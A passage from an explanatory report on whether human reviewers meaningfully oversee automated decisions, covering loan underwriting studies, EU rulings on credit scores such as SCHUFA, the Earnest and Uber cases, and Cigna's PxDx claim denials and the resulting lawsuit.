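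The study gives applicants little reason to hope that a human reviewer will be more lenient than the score. Woo and colleagues attribute the higher rates partly to caution, because a reviewer may suffer more when a loan defaults than when a good borrower pays too much, and so leans towards charging more. Both kinds of review can make a lender's predictions more accurate, but the electrician's officer used a fact to rescue a good applicant, while these reviewers, on average, used their judgment to charge people more.

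### Car loans when the pandemic arrived

Using a model fitted to past loans means assuming that future borrowers will behave roughly as past ones did. In *When Models Fail*, a poster at the American Finance Association's 2026 meeting, Khoei (2026) tested what happened when that assumption broke. Khoei asks why many car lenders still employ underwriters when automated lending has been so successful, and answers that people protect a lender when conditions change in ways the model's training data did not include.

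Khoei used records on millions of car loans from 23 US lenders, 12 of them captive lenders, which are owned by carmakers. Some lenders used both human and automated review, and small differences around certain thresholds decided which one an application received. Borrowers just above and just below a threshold should be similar, so Khoei could compare their loans almost as if the lender had chosen the type of review at random. Khoei also compared lenders that relied wholly on automation with lenders that used a mixture.

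Both comparisons used a method called difference-in-differences, which measures how much more one group changed than another. With invented default rates, it works like this:

| Loans | Before the pandemic | After it began | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decided by software | 4.0% | 6.0% | 2.0 points |
| Decided by a person | 4.5% | 5.5% | 1.0 point |

The estimate is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0 percentage point, which is how much more the automated loans deteriorated. The subtraction removes any gap the groups started with.

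In the real data, automated loans deteriorated relative to loans underwritten by humans, by what Khoei calls a substantial amount. The change was greatest among high-risk borrowers, whose jobs and incomes the pandemic was more likely to disrupt. Lenders that relied only on software also faced higher default risk than lenders that used both software and human underwriters. They charged higher prices too, which Khoei interprets as passing part of the risk on to customers.

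Khoei's result does not overturn the experiment by Jansen and colleagues, because it compares how much each group of loans worsened, while the experiment compared which group did better. In the invented table, software starts ahead and ends behind. But if the human loans had gone from 5.5% to 6.5%, the estimate would still be 1.0 point and software would have stayed ahead. Khoei's result shows that the advantage of automation shrinks or reverses in a shock, depending on the starting gap at each lender.

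The sharper disagreement is about risky borrowers. Jansen and colleagues found that underwriters did worst with them, while Khoei found that software's performance declined most with them. Timing may explain both findings. The first version of the results from Jansen's experiment appeared in 2020, so its loans almost certainly came from ordinary years, when past patterns still held and the algorithm could apply them more consistently than people did. In a pandemic, an algorithm would apply last year's pattern to a waiter whose restaurant has just closed, while an underwriter could at least ask where he works.

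It is less certain how the underwriters did better. They may have weighed each borrower's new circumstances, as Khoei suggests, or they may just have become stricter with everyone who looked risky. Stricter lending would lower defaults without any insight into individuals, and a lender could do it by raising the cut-off. The pandemic was also a single, very unusual shock, with large government payments to households, so a different recession might not give the same result.

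A lender could reasonably treat underwriters as a kind of insurance. Suppose that keeping them costs $1 million in lost profit in a normal year and saves $8 million in a year when the model fails. They pay for themselves if the model fails more often than about one year in nine. But each year without a failure makes the case for dismissing them look stronger, and a lender that has dismissed them can't replace them immediately, as the SBA's slow recruitment in 2020 suggests.

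Newer software that can read a bank statement or a hospital letter might supply some of the facts that lenders have needed a loan officer to obtain. None of these studies tests such software. The LendingClub records end in 2020, and the car-loan experiment is about as old.

### Does discretion let in favouritism?

An underwriter who can approve the electrician can also approve a friend, or turn someone down because of where they live. Critics of overrides can cite the case of Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with the company on 10 July 2025, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest denied the allegations and any breach of the law, and no court tested the allegations.

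Earnest's models recommended whether to approve an applicant and at what interest rate. Its written policy required a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve any exception. But until 2018, ordinary underwriters could override the models on both approval and price, according to the settlement text, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Unlike in most cases in this report, staff used more discretion than the procedure allowed.

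Earnest had a five-page list of factors for underwriters to consider but no written policy on how to balance them. Some underwriters believed that certain careers predicted high incomes, so an applicant who worked at a top law firm could get a better rate than the score implied. The office alleges that applicants with similar finances sometimes got different outcomes. In internal messages, staff discussed individual underwriters' biases and worried that colleagues were misapplying adjustments. Earnest also had no practice of recording exceptions, so it would have had no records for the tracking that the FDIC describes.

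That supports the objection to unrecorded discretion, but the office's allegations about the software are at least as serious. Until September 2017, one of Earnest's models used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which the office says made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than white ones. The specific racial disparity in the settlement concerns this variable, not the underwriters' overrides. Until June 2023, an automatic rule also rejected anyone without at least a green card, the US permit for permanent residence, before their creditworthiness was assessed.

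The office also alleges that Earnest designed a later model, at least in part, to replicate its earlier lending decisions, which it calls arbitrary and unfair. If so, automation preserved the underwriters' habits after their discretion had gone. The 95% success rate in *Managers versus Machines* shows how easily that can happen, because a program that learns to copy people's choices copies the bad ones as well. (Experiments on the opposite problem, reviewers who follow a biased recommendation, come later.)

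Earnest's staff sometimes could not check the software. US law requires a lender to give a refused applicant specific reasons. When Earnest's system failed to produce one, an employee had to work out why the model had declined the application without being able to see how it reached that result. Employees who refused applicants themselves picked reasons from a drop-down menu, and if the true reason was not listed, they chose another. Applicants could therefore get letters that gave the wrong reason even though an employee had completed them.

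The settlement allows Earnest to use human underwriters' judgment if it trains them in fair-lending law, reviews their decisions every year, puts controls on overrides of scores and prices, and keeps records of the decisions for at least four years. Earnest may not use the college default rate or school rankings in its models, and it must let staff report concerns about algorithmic bias without repercussions. The records and reviews are meant to address arbitrary overrides, and they also give the lender the evidence it needs to tell useful judgment from favouritism.

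Federal supervisors took the opposite approach to disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral, such as one based on college default rates, falls harder on a protected group. On 14 July 2025, four days after the announcement, the OCC removed references to disparate impact from its examiners' handbook, *Fair Lending* (2023). An officer who treats similar applicants differently because of their race commits disparate treatment, which is still unlawful. Examiners at national banks therefore have less reason to question a scorecard's variables but as much reason as before to question an officer's overrides, which gives a cautious bank another motive to leave the decision to the score.

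## Credit scores in Europe: when a bank's human decision does not count

American supervisors mostly worry that loan officers will use too much discretion, whereas European data-protection law addresses the risk that no person will really have decided. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts important decisions that software makes alone. Credit agencies used to argue that Article 22 did not apply to them because they only supplied a score and the bank decided. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, rejected that argument for scores on which lenders rely heavily. The ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called the SCHUFA case, after the German agency that produced the score.

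### The refused applicant

A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA is a private company that sells businesses scores that estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan.

OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but would not reveal which factors it had used or how much each counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that its business customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

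She complained to the data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who declined to act against SCHUFA. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22. In such referrals, the CJEU interprets EU law, while the national court finds the facts and decides the dispute.

### What Article 22 forbids

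Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Although the article is worded as a right, the CJEU reads it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

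Software may decide alone only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. In all three cases the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

A bank's decision therefore falls outside Article 22 if a loan officer really takes part in making it, as in the electrician's referral. If software decides alone under one of the exceptions, the applicant can ask for a person to intervene afterwards.

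### The court's reasoning

The CJEU's argument ran as follows.

1. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, if it rests solely on automated processing, and if it significantly affects the person.
2. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble says that the term may include a "measure". The term is broad enough to cover the calculation of someone's probability of repaying.
3. SCHUFA calculates that probability automatically from personal data.
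4. The result significantly affects the applicant if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, too low a score leads to a refusal in almost all cases.
5. In those circumstances, producing the score is itself an automated decision, and the agency needs one of the exceptions to do it lawfully.

The CJEU treated the credit score as a decision, not just a forecast, because it saw a gap in protection and a way round the law if only the bank's act counted. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. SCHUFA would not owe OQ that information, since it would not have decided anything, and the bank might owe it but generally would not have it. SCHUFA's scoring would also fall outside the safeguards in Article 22, even though it had largely determined the outcome.

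That is a good reason to read "decision" broadly, though it rests more on the law's purpose than on the word's ordinary meaning. The broad reading also has an odd result for human review, because the court looked for human involvement only inside SCHUFA, where there was none. A loan officer at the bank matters only as evidence of how heavily the bank relies on the score. Even if she reads every file, the agency's score still counts as an automated decision if she refuses nearly everyone whose score is low. The court did not decide whether the bank's own refusal was also automated.

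The CJEU did not ban credit scores. The Wiesbaden court thought that section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act was the only provision of German law that could authorise SCHUFA's scoring. It doubted that the section was valid, partly because it regulates the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but noted that if the section were invalid, SCHUFA would be in breach of the prohibition.

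### How strongly is "strongly"?

The CJEU set no percentage. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, pointed out that the outcome depended on what the Wiesbaden court had found about banks' practices. Another court with different evidence could reach a different result about the same kind of score.

A high refusal rate among applicants with low credit scores is only limited evidence that a bank relies on the scores, because the same debts can cause both the low score and the refusal. Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 applications from people with low agency scores, and each refuses 950. The first refuses applicants automatically and makes an exception for 50 long-standing customers, so it clearly draws strongly on the score. At the second, officers read every file and find that 950 applicants already have more debt than they can afford, which is also why their scores are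 low. These officers may hardly need the score to reach their decisions.

The second bank could test how much the score affects its decisions by hiding it on a sample of files and letting officers decide. If they still refused about 95%, the score would be adding little. If they refused 60%, it would be deciding the outcome for about a third of these applicants. The ruling does not call for such a test, but the test fits the court's description of a score that triggers Article 22, one that "plays a determining role".

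The ruling also leaves unclear how much weight makes an agency's score decisive when a lender combines it with income and account history in its own scorecard, as many do. The finding about refusals concerned low scores, so it is unclear whether the ruling covers a higher score that might not win anyone a loan by itself but could determine the interest rate. The legal status of an agency's score depends on what lenders do with it. The agency could ask them to promise not to rely on the score too heavily, but a promise would be little evidence of what their loan officers do each day.

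### What makes a person's involvement count

A bank that claims its own decision falls outside Article 22 has to show that a person was really involved. Europe's data-protection authorities set out a test in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", and oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A review does not count as human involvement if the reviewer routinely applies the system's output without influencing the result.

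These guidelines are short, and regulators have since tried to make them more practical. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), focuses on what reviewers can add. An algorithm may treat an unusually large amount as a sign of fraud when a person would notice a misplaced comma. It may also misinterpret an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected. The authority thinks a decision may still be solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge whether such facts matter. The final version followed on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

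The draft also describes how a reviewer can end up deferring to a score despite having every formal right to disagree with it. In one example, an interviewer believes that a candidate lacks leadership, but software has rated the candidate 9 based on a cover letter. The interviewer starts to doubt himself because a score is easier to defend than an impression. A loan officer who wants to approve a man with a score of 605 has the same difficulty, at least until she has the hospital letter. The order of information on the screen can make this worse, since people tend to stick with whatever they see first.

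The Dutch authority does not assume that more human judgment is always better. Reviewers have biases, and applicants may find a reviewer's requests for more information intrusive or burdensome. The draft is explicitly not a checklist and sets no ideal time per case.

Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the system is deciding by itself and to put effective oversight around it. It calls human oversight meaningful only if it improves the quality of the decisions. By that definition, a reviewer who read everything and often disagreed with the system would still fail if her changes made the results worse. Under the 2018 guidelines, she needs to be able to influence the result but does not have to improve it. The EDPS says that it is not interpreting the law, so a bank that met the guidelines but not the EDPS definition would have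 a reasonable defence.

The bank would need evidence for either test, because the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply. The Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, had this problem with software that selects people for checks. According to its summary, the data-protection authority was concerned that human intervention after a selection was not always meaningful, or that the tax administration had not yet been able to show that it was. This mattered because, according to a letter from the Dutch government, the same authority had concluded that automated risk selection needs no special law if any consequences come only after meaningful human intervention.

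A bank's evidence might include which files officers opened, how long they spent on them and what reasons they gave. Training counts too. The Dutch authority cites an Austrian judgment that an organisation must train and instruct its assessors not to accept an algorithm's results uncritically.

### Uber's human reviewers

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after concluding that they were committing fraud, and the drivers lost significant income. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, records that there was no personal contact. Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but on 4 April 2023 the court rejected the claim of human involvement.

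The court found that the reviews were merely symbolic, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. It held that Uber had based the deactivations solely on automated processing, as the law firm BDK Advokati explains in *Uber judgment*. It also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information that the drivers needed to understand the decisions.

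Uber's reviewers worked for the company that made the decision, so the Amsterdam court could examine what they did. In the SCHUFA case, the people worked at the bank, while a separate agency ran the scoring software. A lender with its own scoring model and loan officers is in the same position as Uber and would have to defend the officers' work directly.

### A right to an explanation

The SCHUFA ruling was meant to help applicants find out why they were turned down, but it did not settle how much an agency has to tell them. That question came up in Austria, where a mobile operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but the information it supplied suggested, if anything, that she was creditworthy.

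An expert appointed by the Vienna administrative court thought the woman who had been scored should get the formula, the values the company had assigned to her, and a list of the scores it had calculated in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU instead held that she has a right to a clear and concise explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not satisfy this right, because she could not be expected to follow either. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

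For a loan, such an explanation might read, "With €2,000 less debt you would have passed." An applicant who repaid €2,000 last month could then point this out to a human reviewer. If a company believes the explanation would expose a trade secret, it must take the matter to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

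The right to an explanation gives lenders another motive to claim human involvement, because the GDPR guarantees it for automated decisions. A bank that persuades a regulator that its officers make the decisions can argue that it no longer owes applicants an explanation or human intervention. The SCHUFA ruling limits the harm to applicants, since the credit agency may still have to explain its score.

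### Changes in British and EU law

UK law still distinguishes decisions made with meaningful human involvement from those made without it, but it now restricts the second kind less. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in UK law, treats a decision as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The ICO's draft guidance applies the same test. A British lender can now generally let software refuse a loan without meeting one of the three EU exceptions, unless the decision uses sensitive data. It must tell the applicant about the decision and allow them to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards still apply if the lender's human review is only nominal. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but do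 not have to follow it.

The European Commission proposed a smaller change to Article 22 in November 2025. At present, a bank that relies on the contract exception can be asked why full automation is necessary if a loan officer could have made the same decision. Under the proposal, the exception could apply even when a person could have decided. The article would also begin by listing when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The existing text applies unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt the change.

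The EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight of AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness, which it classes as high-risk unless they are used to detect financial fraud. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to disregard or reverse an output. Lenders that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties apply whether or not a decision is solely automated under the GDPR, and they do not require a person to read each application.

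These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and moved the date for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review reported the new timetable that July. The postponement affects only the AI Act, so European banks still have to comply with Article 22.

### The US rule: reasons without a reviewer

American credit law allows software to make the whole lending decision, and it gives a refused applicant a right to reasons but not to a human reviewer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

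The official commentary on Regulation B covers lenders with a band of borderline scores like the electrician's. If software alone refuses the applicant, the reasons in the refusal letter must come from the factors in the score. If the score falls in the band and an officer refuses after her own assessment, the reasons must come from both the score and her assessment. The lender may use either process, as long as the letter describes the one that took place.

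OQ would have learned more from an American lender. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that refuses someone on the basis of a bureau's score to disclose the score and the main factors that hurt it, and to name the bureau. She could then have disputed any wrong entries with the bureau, which would have had to investigate. So the gap that worried the CJEU, where neither the agency nor the bank explains the score, is narrower in the United States. But the law would not have given her a person at the bank with power to look at her whole situation. (Rules for health insurers differ, as the next two sections describe.)

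### Two overrides in 10,000 cases

Imagine a clerk at a European bank who reviews loan recommendations based mostly on a credit agency's score. Her job description lets her override any of them, but she has done so twice in 10,000 cases. When an inspector asks why she overrides so few, she says the score is usually right.

The clerk may have been right to override the score so rarely, because a low override rate can result from a good score as well as from a careless reviewer. But if she caught every mistake, the score was wrong in only two of 10,000 cases. That would be extraordinary for any credit score, since many people with low scores would have repaid. However, a clerk can correct only the errors that a file reveals, and there may have been few of those.

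Under the 2018 guidelines, her written authority helps the bank's case, and the two overrides show that the software accepts her changes. Her answer helps less because it is about the score rather than the applicants. The inspector would want to know whether she read their files. At ten minutes each, 10,000 files would take about 1,667 hours, or most of a working year. If she finished them in eight 40-hour weeks, she averaged less than two minutes per file.

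The clerk might also have a reason to keep quiet. At Polish job centres, staff rarely corrected the results of an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories. A trainer had warned them that the ministry would check any corrections and that they would "have to explain themselves", according to research cited by the Dutch Data Protection Authority. If the clerk's manager has given a similar warning, the authority in her job description means little in practice.

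On these facts alone, the bank would probably fail to prove meaningful involvement. The law sets no minimum number of overrides, and adding one would be a mistake because a clerk with a quota would start changing correct decisions. The Dutch authority treats a count of overrides as a starting point for further investigation. Records of her reading and reasons could still provide the proof the bank needs, as could tests with planted errors, which a later section explains.

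Even a diligent clerk might not protect the agency. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants had low scores, and she used both of her overrides to approve applicants from that group. The bank would have refused 1,998 of the 2,000, or 99.9%, which easily fits "almost all cases". A court could accept that she made the bank's decision herself and still rule that the agency's score was an automated decision about the same loan.

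A British lender with the same clerk and the same doubtful records would have to offer applicants the safeguards for automated decisions. In the United States, the clerk's two overrides would not affect whether the refusal letters were lawful. If she refused people for low scores without looking further, the lender would meet the notice rules by naming the factors that had actually lowered the scores.

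## Cigna's claim denials: a doctor's signature in about a second

An American lender may let software refuse a loan with no person involved, but many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses to pay on medical grounds. At Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, doctors signed such refusals in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported this in March 2023 with The Capitol Forum, drawing on internal company records and interviews with former staff. Cigna calls the article misleading, and a lawsuit over the practice is still under way.

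### How PxDx works

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a blood test for vitamin D deficiency in the autumn of 2021. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill. A medical director, one of the doctors Cigna employs to review claims, had signed the denial letter, which said the test was not "medically necessary".

The refusal came from a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Medical bills carry codes for the procedure and the diagnosis. For certain procedures, Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses that justify payment, and software compares each bill with the list. If the diagnosis is on the list, the software pays the claim with no human action. Otherwise, it marks the claim for denial and puts it in a medical director's queue.

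Former employees told ProPublica that medical directors signed the denials in batches without seeing patient records, though the claims were formally referred to them for review. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. Team leads at the SBA had approved loans in much the same way.

Alan Muney, a former Cigna executive who helped build PxDx, explained the reasons for it to ProPublica. In an ordinary medical denial, a nurse screens the claim and a medical director reviews it, which can cost the insurer a few hundred dollars. Many tests cost no more than that, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay for them without review. PxDx made it cheap to deny those claims as well. In 2014, for example, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. It added the test to the PxDx list after its officials estimated that doing so would produce more than 17,800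 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial.

Cigna had been approving claims for tests like this one unread before it began denying them, also unread, so this was not a case of doctors gradually ceasing to read the files. A former official who helped conceive the system said he and his colleagues thought it might fall into a legal grey zone, but that the company's lawyers approved it.

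### Why the denial needs a doctor

Under California law, only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues may deny a request for care as medically unnecessary. The state's insurance regulations also require a "thorough, fair and objective" investigation of a claim. Maryland requires the insurer's doctors to be objective and flexible when they evaluate a case. Its insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply.

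These rules apply to refusals on medical grounds. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public insurance programmes, also have software that blocks wrongly coded claims, but according to ProPublica it does not reject them on medical grounds. Cigna told van Terheyden that he had not needed the test, which is a clinical judgment. If it had returned his bill to the laboratory as miscoded, it might not have needed a doctor.

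### 300,000 denials in 100 hours

Cigna's records showed that its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, that comes to about 100 hours of work for all the doctors combined.

The medical director who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in January and February, or about 60,000 a month. Reviewing 60,000 claims for five minutes each would take 5,000 hours, but a 31-day month has only 744. At 1.2 seconds per claim, it takes 20 hours. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have kept about 74 doctors busy full-time for the two months. Muney acknowledged that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors, and called it inefficient.

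An average can hide some careful reviews, but it limits how many there can have been:

share of cases that took at least *t* seconds ≤ 1.2 ÷ *t*

The doctors could have spent five minutes on at most 1,200 of the 300,000 claims (0.4%), and only if they spent no time on the rest. They could have spent a full minute on at most 2%.

If the records are right, then in nearly all of these cases Cigna's doctors cannot have read the patient's file. But van Terheyden could not use the average alone to prove that nobody had read his, because it doesn't identify the exceptions. It also doesn't show whether a particular denial was wrong, since the list may be medically sound and the bill may carry a diagnosis that doesn't justify the test. ProPublica does not explain how Cigna measured the time. If Cigna counted only the time a doctor spent clicking "submit", the average would leave out any earlier reading,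 although the former doctors' accounts make earlier reading unlikely.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. In a later public statement, Cigna said PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screening. PxDx checks claims after treatment, when the bill arrives, so it does not stop anyone from receiving care. It automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and its denials amount to less than 1% of all the claims Cigna receives. The treating doctor can appeal a denied claim or resubmit it with an updated diagnosis code. Cigna said most patients pay nothing extra because providers in its network should not bill them for a PxDx denial.

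The company also said that PxDx is simple sorting technology without algorithms or artificial intelligence, and that Medicare and other insurers have similar processes. It said its medical directors review the mismatches and have no incentive to deny them. In a press release, Cigna (2023) presented the tool as a way to pay doctors faster. In court, Cigna (2024) called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and argued that the plaintiffs in the resulting lawsuits misunderstood how PxDx works and when the company uses it. According to Cigna, PxDx only checks whether a patient's plan covers a treatment.

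These figures are compatible with ProPublica's. If the 300,000 denials were the 6% of checked claims that PxDx did not pay, PxDx checked about 5 million claims in the two months and paid 4.7 million. If the denials were also less than 1% of all claims, Cigna received more than 30 million claims in that period, which is plausible for an insurer with 18 million members.

However, the 94% consists of claims that never reached a doctor. To judge the doctors' review, we would need to know how many of the other 6% a medical director decided to pay, and Cigna's statement doesn't include that figure. Whether PxDx counts as an algorithm matters even less, since simpler software doesn't help a patient whose file nobody read. It is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though a very simple one, because it compares codes with a list.

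Cigna has a better point about coding. *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark*, an article in the trade publication RACmonitor, notes that ProPublica did not report which diagnosis codes van Terheyden's doctor had sent to the laboratory. The laboratory billed Cigna for several tests, and Cigna refused only the vitamin D test. If the doctor had left out a code justifying that test, the software applied Cigna's list correctly. A medical director who opened the file might still have noticed the bone pain and asked for the missing code.

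Cigna also says that savings from PxDx go to its clients and that it does not profit from denying claims. That makes sense where an employer pays its workers' medical bills and hires Cigna to run the plan. But the six plaintiffs in the lawsuit allege that Cigna both funded and administered the plans of five of them, and under such a plan Cigna saves its own money when it doesn't pay a claim.

### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

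Suzanne Kisting-Leung and a second patient sued Cigna in a federal court in California on 24 July 2023. Cigna had refused to pay for one patient's ultrasound and the other's vitamin D test, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Cigna sued over new AI-powered claims system*. Their first complaint relied on state law, as Georgetown Law's *Kisting-Leung et al v. Cigna Corporation et al* records, and they amended it three times over the next year. The *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) has six plaintiffs. It adds claims under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, and keeps one under California's Unfair Competition Law.

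The main ruling so far is the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California. On such a motion, a court generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach of the law. The order mentions the 1.2-second figure only as an allegation, which the plaintiffs took from ProPublica.

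The court examined evidence on whether PxDx had handled the claims of three plaintiffs, including Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that no such letters existed for these three. The plaintiffs offered no contrary evidence, so the court found no genuine dispute that Cigna had handled their claims without PxDx. Cigna had said in its public statement that most ultrasounds do not go through PxDx.

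For the other three plaintiffs, the court had to decide whether a doctor's signature on a batch is enough. Their plans said that a medical director would determine medical necessity, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using PxDx. The court held that the plan's plain language does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It also held that the alleged conduct would violate California's physician rule, because doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. The court was interpreting the plan and the statute, and the plaintiffs still have to prove what Cigna's doctors did.

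Cigna won on other points. The court dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits because none had identified a plan term that entitled them to the money. It also dismissed two of Randall Rentsch's three claims because he filed them too late, partly because Cigna had mentioned PxDx in a denial letter it sent him in 2016. The plaintiffs could have amended again, but the third complaint remained in force, and Cigna (2025) answered it that May.

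Two named plaintiffs remain after the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). By late August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether the two can represent a wider class of patients, and the plaintiffs propose to file their arguments by 29 October. The lawyers are sharing witness interviews with a similar case in Connecticut, Snyder v. Cigna. The documents might show, for example, whether a medical director could open a file from the queue, which an average review time can't show.

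### What appeals can't show

The plaintiffs allege that Cigna knew it could wrongly deny claims without consequences because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. They cite a study by KFF, a health-policy research organisation, of plans sold on the public insurance marketplaces in 2021. Rogin, reporting for PBS News Hour on what appear to be the same federal data, says insurers issued more than 49 million denials that year and customers appealed about 0.2% of them.

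The 0.2% is therefore a share of denials, not of policyholders. Someone who appeals one of ten denials has appealed only 10% of them, but still counts as a policyholder who appealed. The data also cover many insurers and every kind of denial, whereas the plaintiffs had Cigna plans through their employers. A Cigna document that ProPublica saw predicted that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. That rate is 25 times as high, but it would still leave nearly all of the denials in place.

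A second figure often accompanies the first, that about 80% of appeals succeed. Its origin is unclear, and it deserves no more weight than any other allegation. Even if it were exactly right, it would not mean that 80% of all denials were wrong. Applied to 300,000 denials, the figures give:

| Share appealed | Appeals | Successful, at 80% | Never appealed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 600 | 480 | 299,400 |
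| 5% | 15,000 | 12,000 | 285,000 |

With only 0.2% of denials appealed, the 480 successful appeals show that at least 0.16% of all denials were wrong. We can't tell from them how many of the 299,400 unappealed denials were also wrong. The appealed denials are probably not typical, because patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal. That would make the success rate higher than the error rate among all denials. But a patient with an equally strong case may pay a $200 bill to avoid the paperwork.

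Appeal outcomes are also an imperfect measure of error. Van Terheyden lost his first appeal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test he was claiming for had just found one. He won only when an independent doctor reviewed the case, seven months after the test. A patient may also win by sending records that the insurer had never received, in which case the first decision may have been reasonable given the information available. If the treating doctor resubmits the bill with a new code, the claim may never count as an appeal. Independent reviews of a random sample of all denials, done by doctors, would give a better estimate of the error rate.

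### Laws that require a doctor to decide

State insurance commissioners and members of Congress raised concerns after the ProPublica article, as Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* reported. In 2024 California passed SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect on 1 January 2025. (Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans available to people on Medicare, come up in the next section.)

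SB 1120 applies when a health plan uses artificial intelligence, an algorithm or other software to review whether care is medically necessary, so PxDx's simplicity would probably not exempt it. The software may not itself deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent professional must make that decision after reviewing and considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances.

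California's older rule specified who may refuse care. SB 1120 also specifies what that person must consider, which they can hardly do without access to the file. But it sets no minimum time per case and no limit on how many cases a doctor may decide in a day. A doctor who signed 50 denials in ten seconds would plainly break the law, but it is much less clear whether one who spent 40 seconds on each, with the file open, would. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires the medical director to use independent medical judgment and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation, but it doesn't set a minimum time either.

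State laws also don't cover many workers, because ERISA largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves. For plans that an insurer funds, the California court held that ERISA does not override the older physician rule. It reasoned that the rule changes the bargain between insurer and customer, since Californians can no longer accept software decisions in exchange for a lower premium.

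A legal minimum review time would be easy to evade, since a doctor could leave a file open while doing something else. It would also waste the doctor's time on bills where the laboratory had typed the wrong code. A daily limit on medical denials per doctor would be harder to evade. Even a generous limit of 200 a day would allow about 4,400 in a month of 22 working days, compared with the 60,000 that one Cigna doctor signed.

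## UnitedHealth and naviHealth: reviewers measured against the algorithm's forecast

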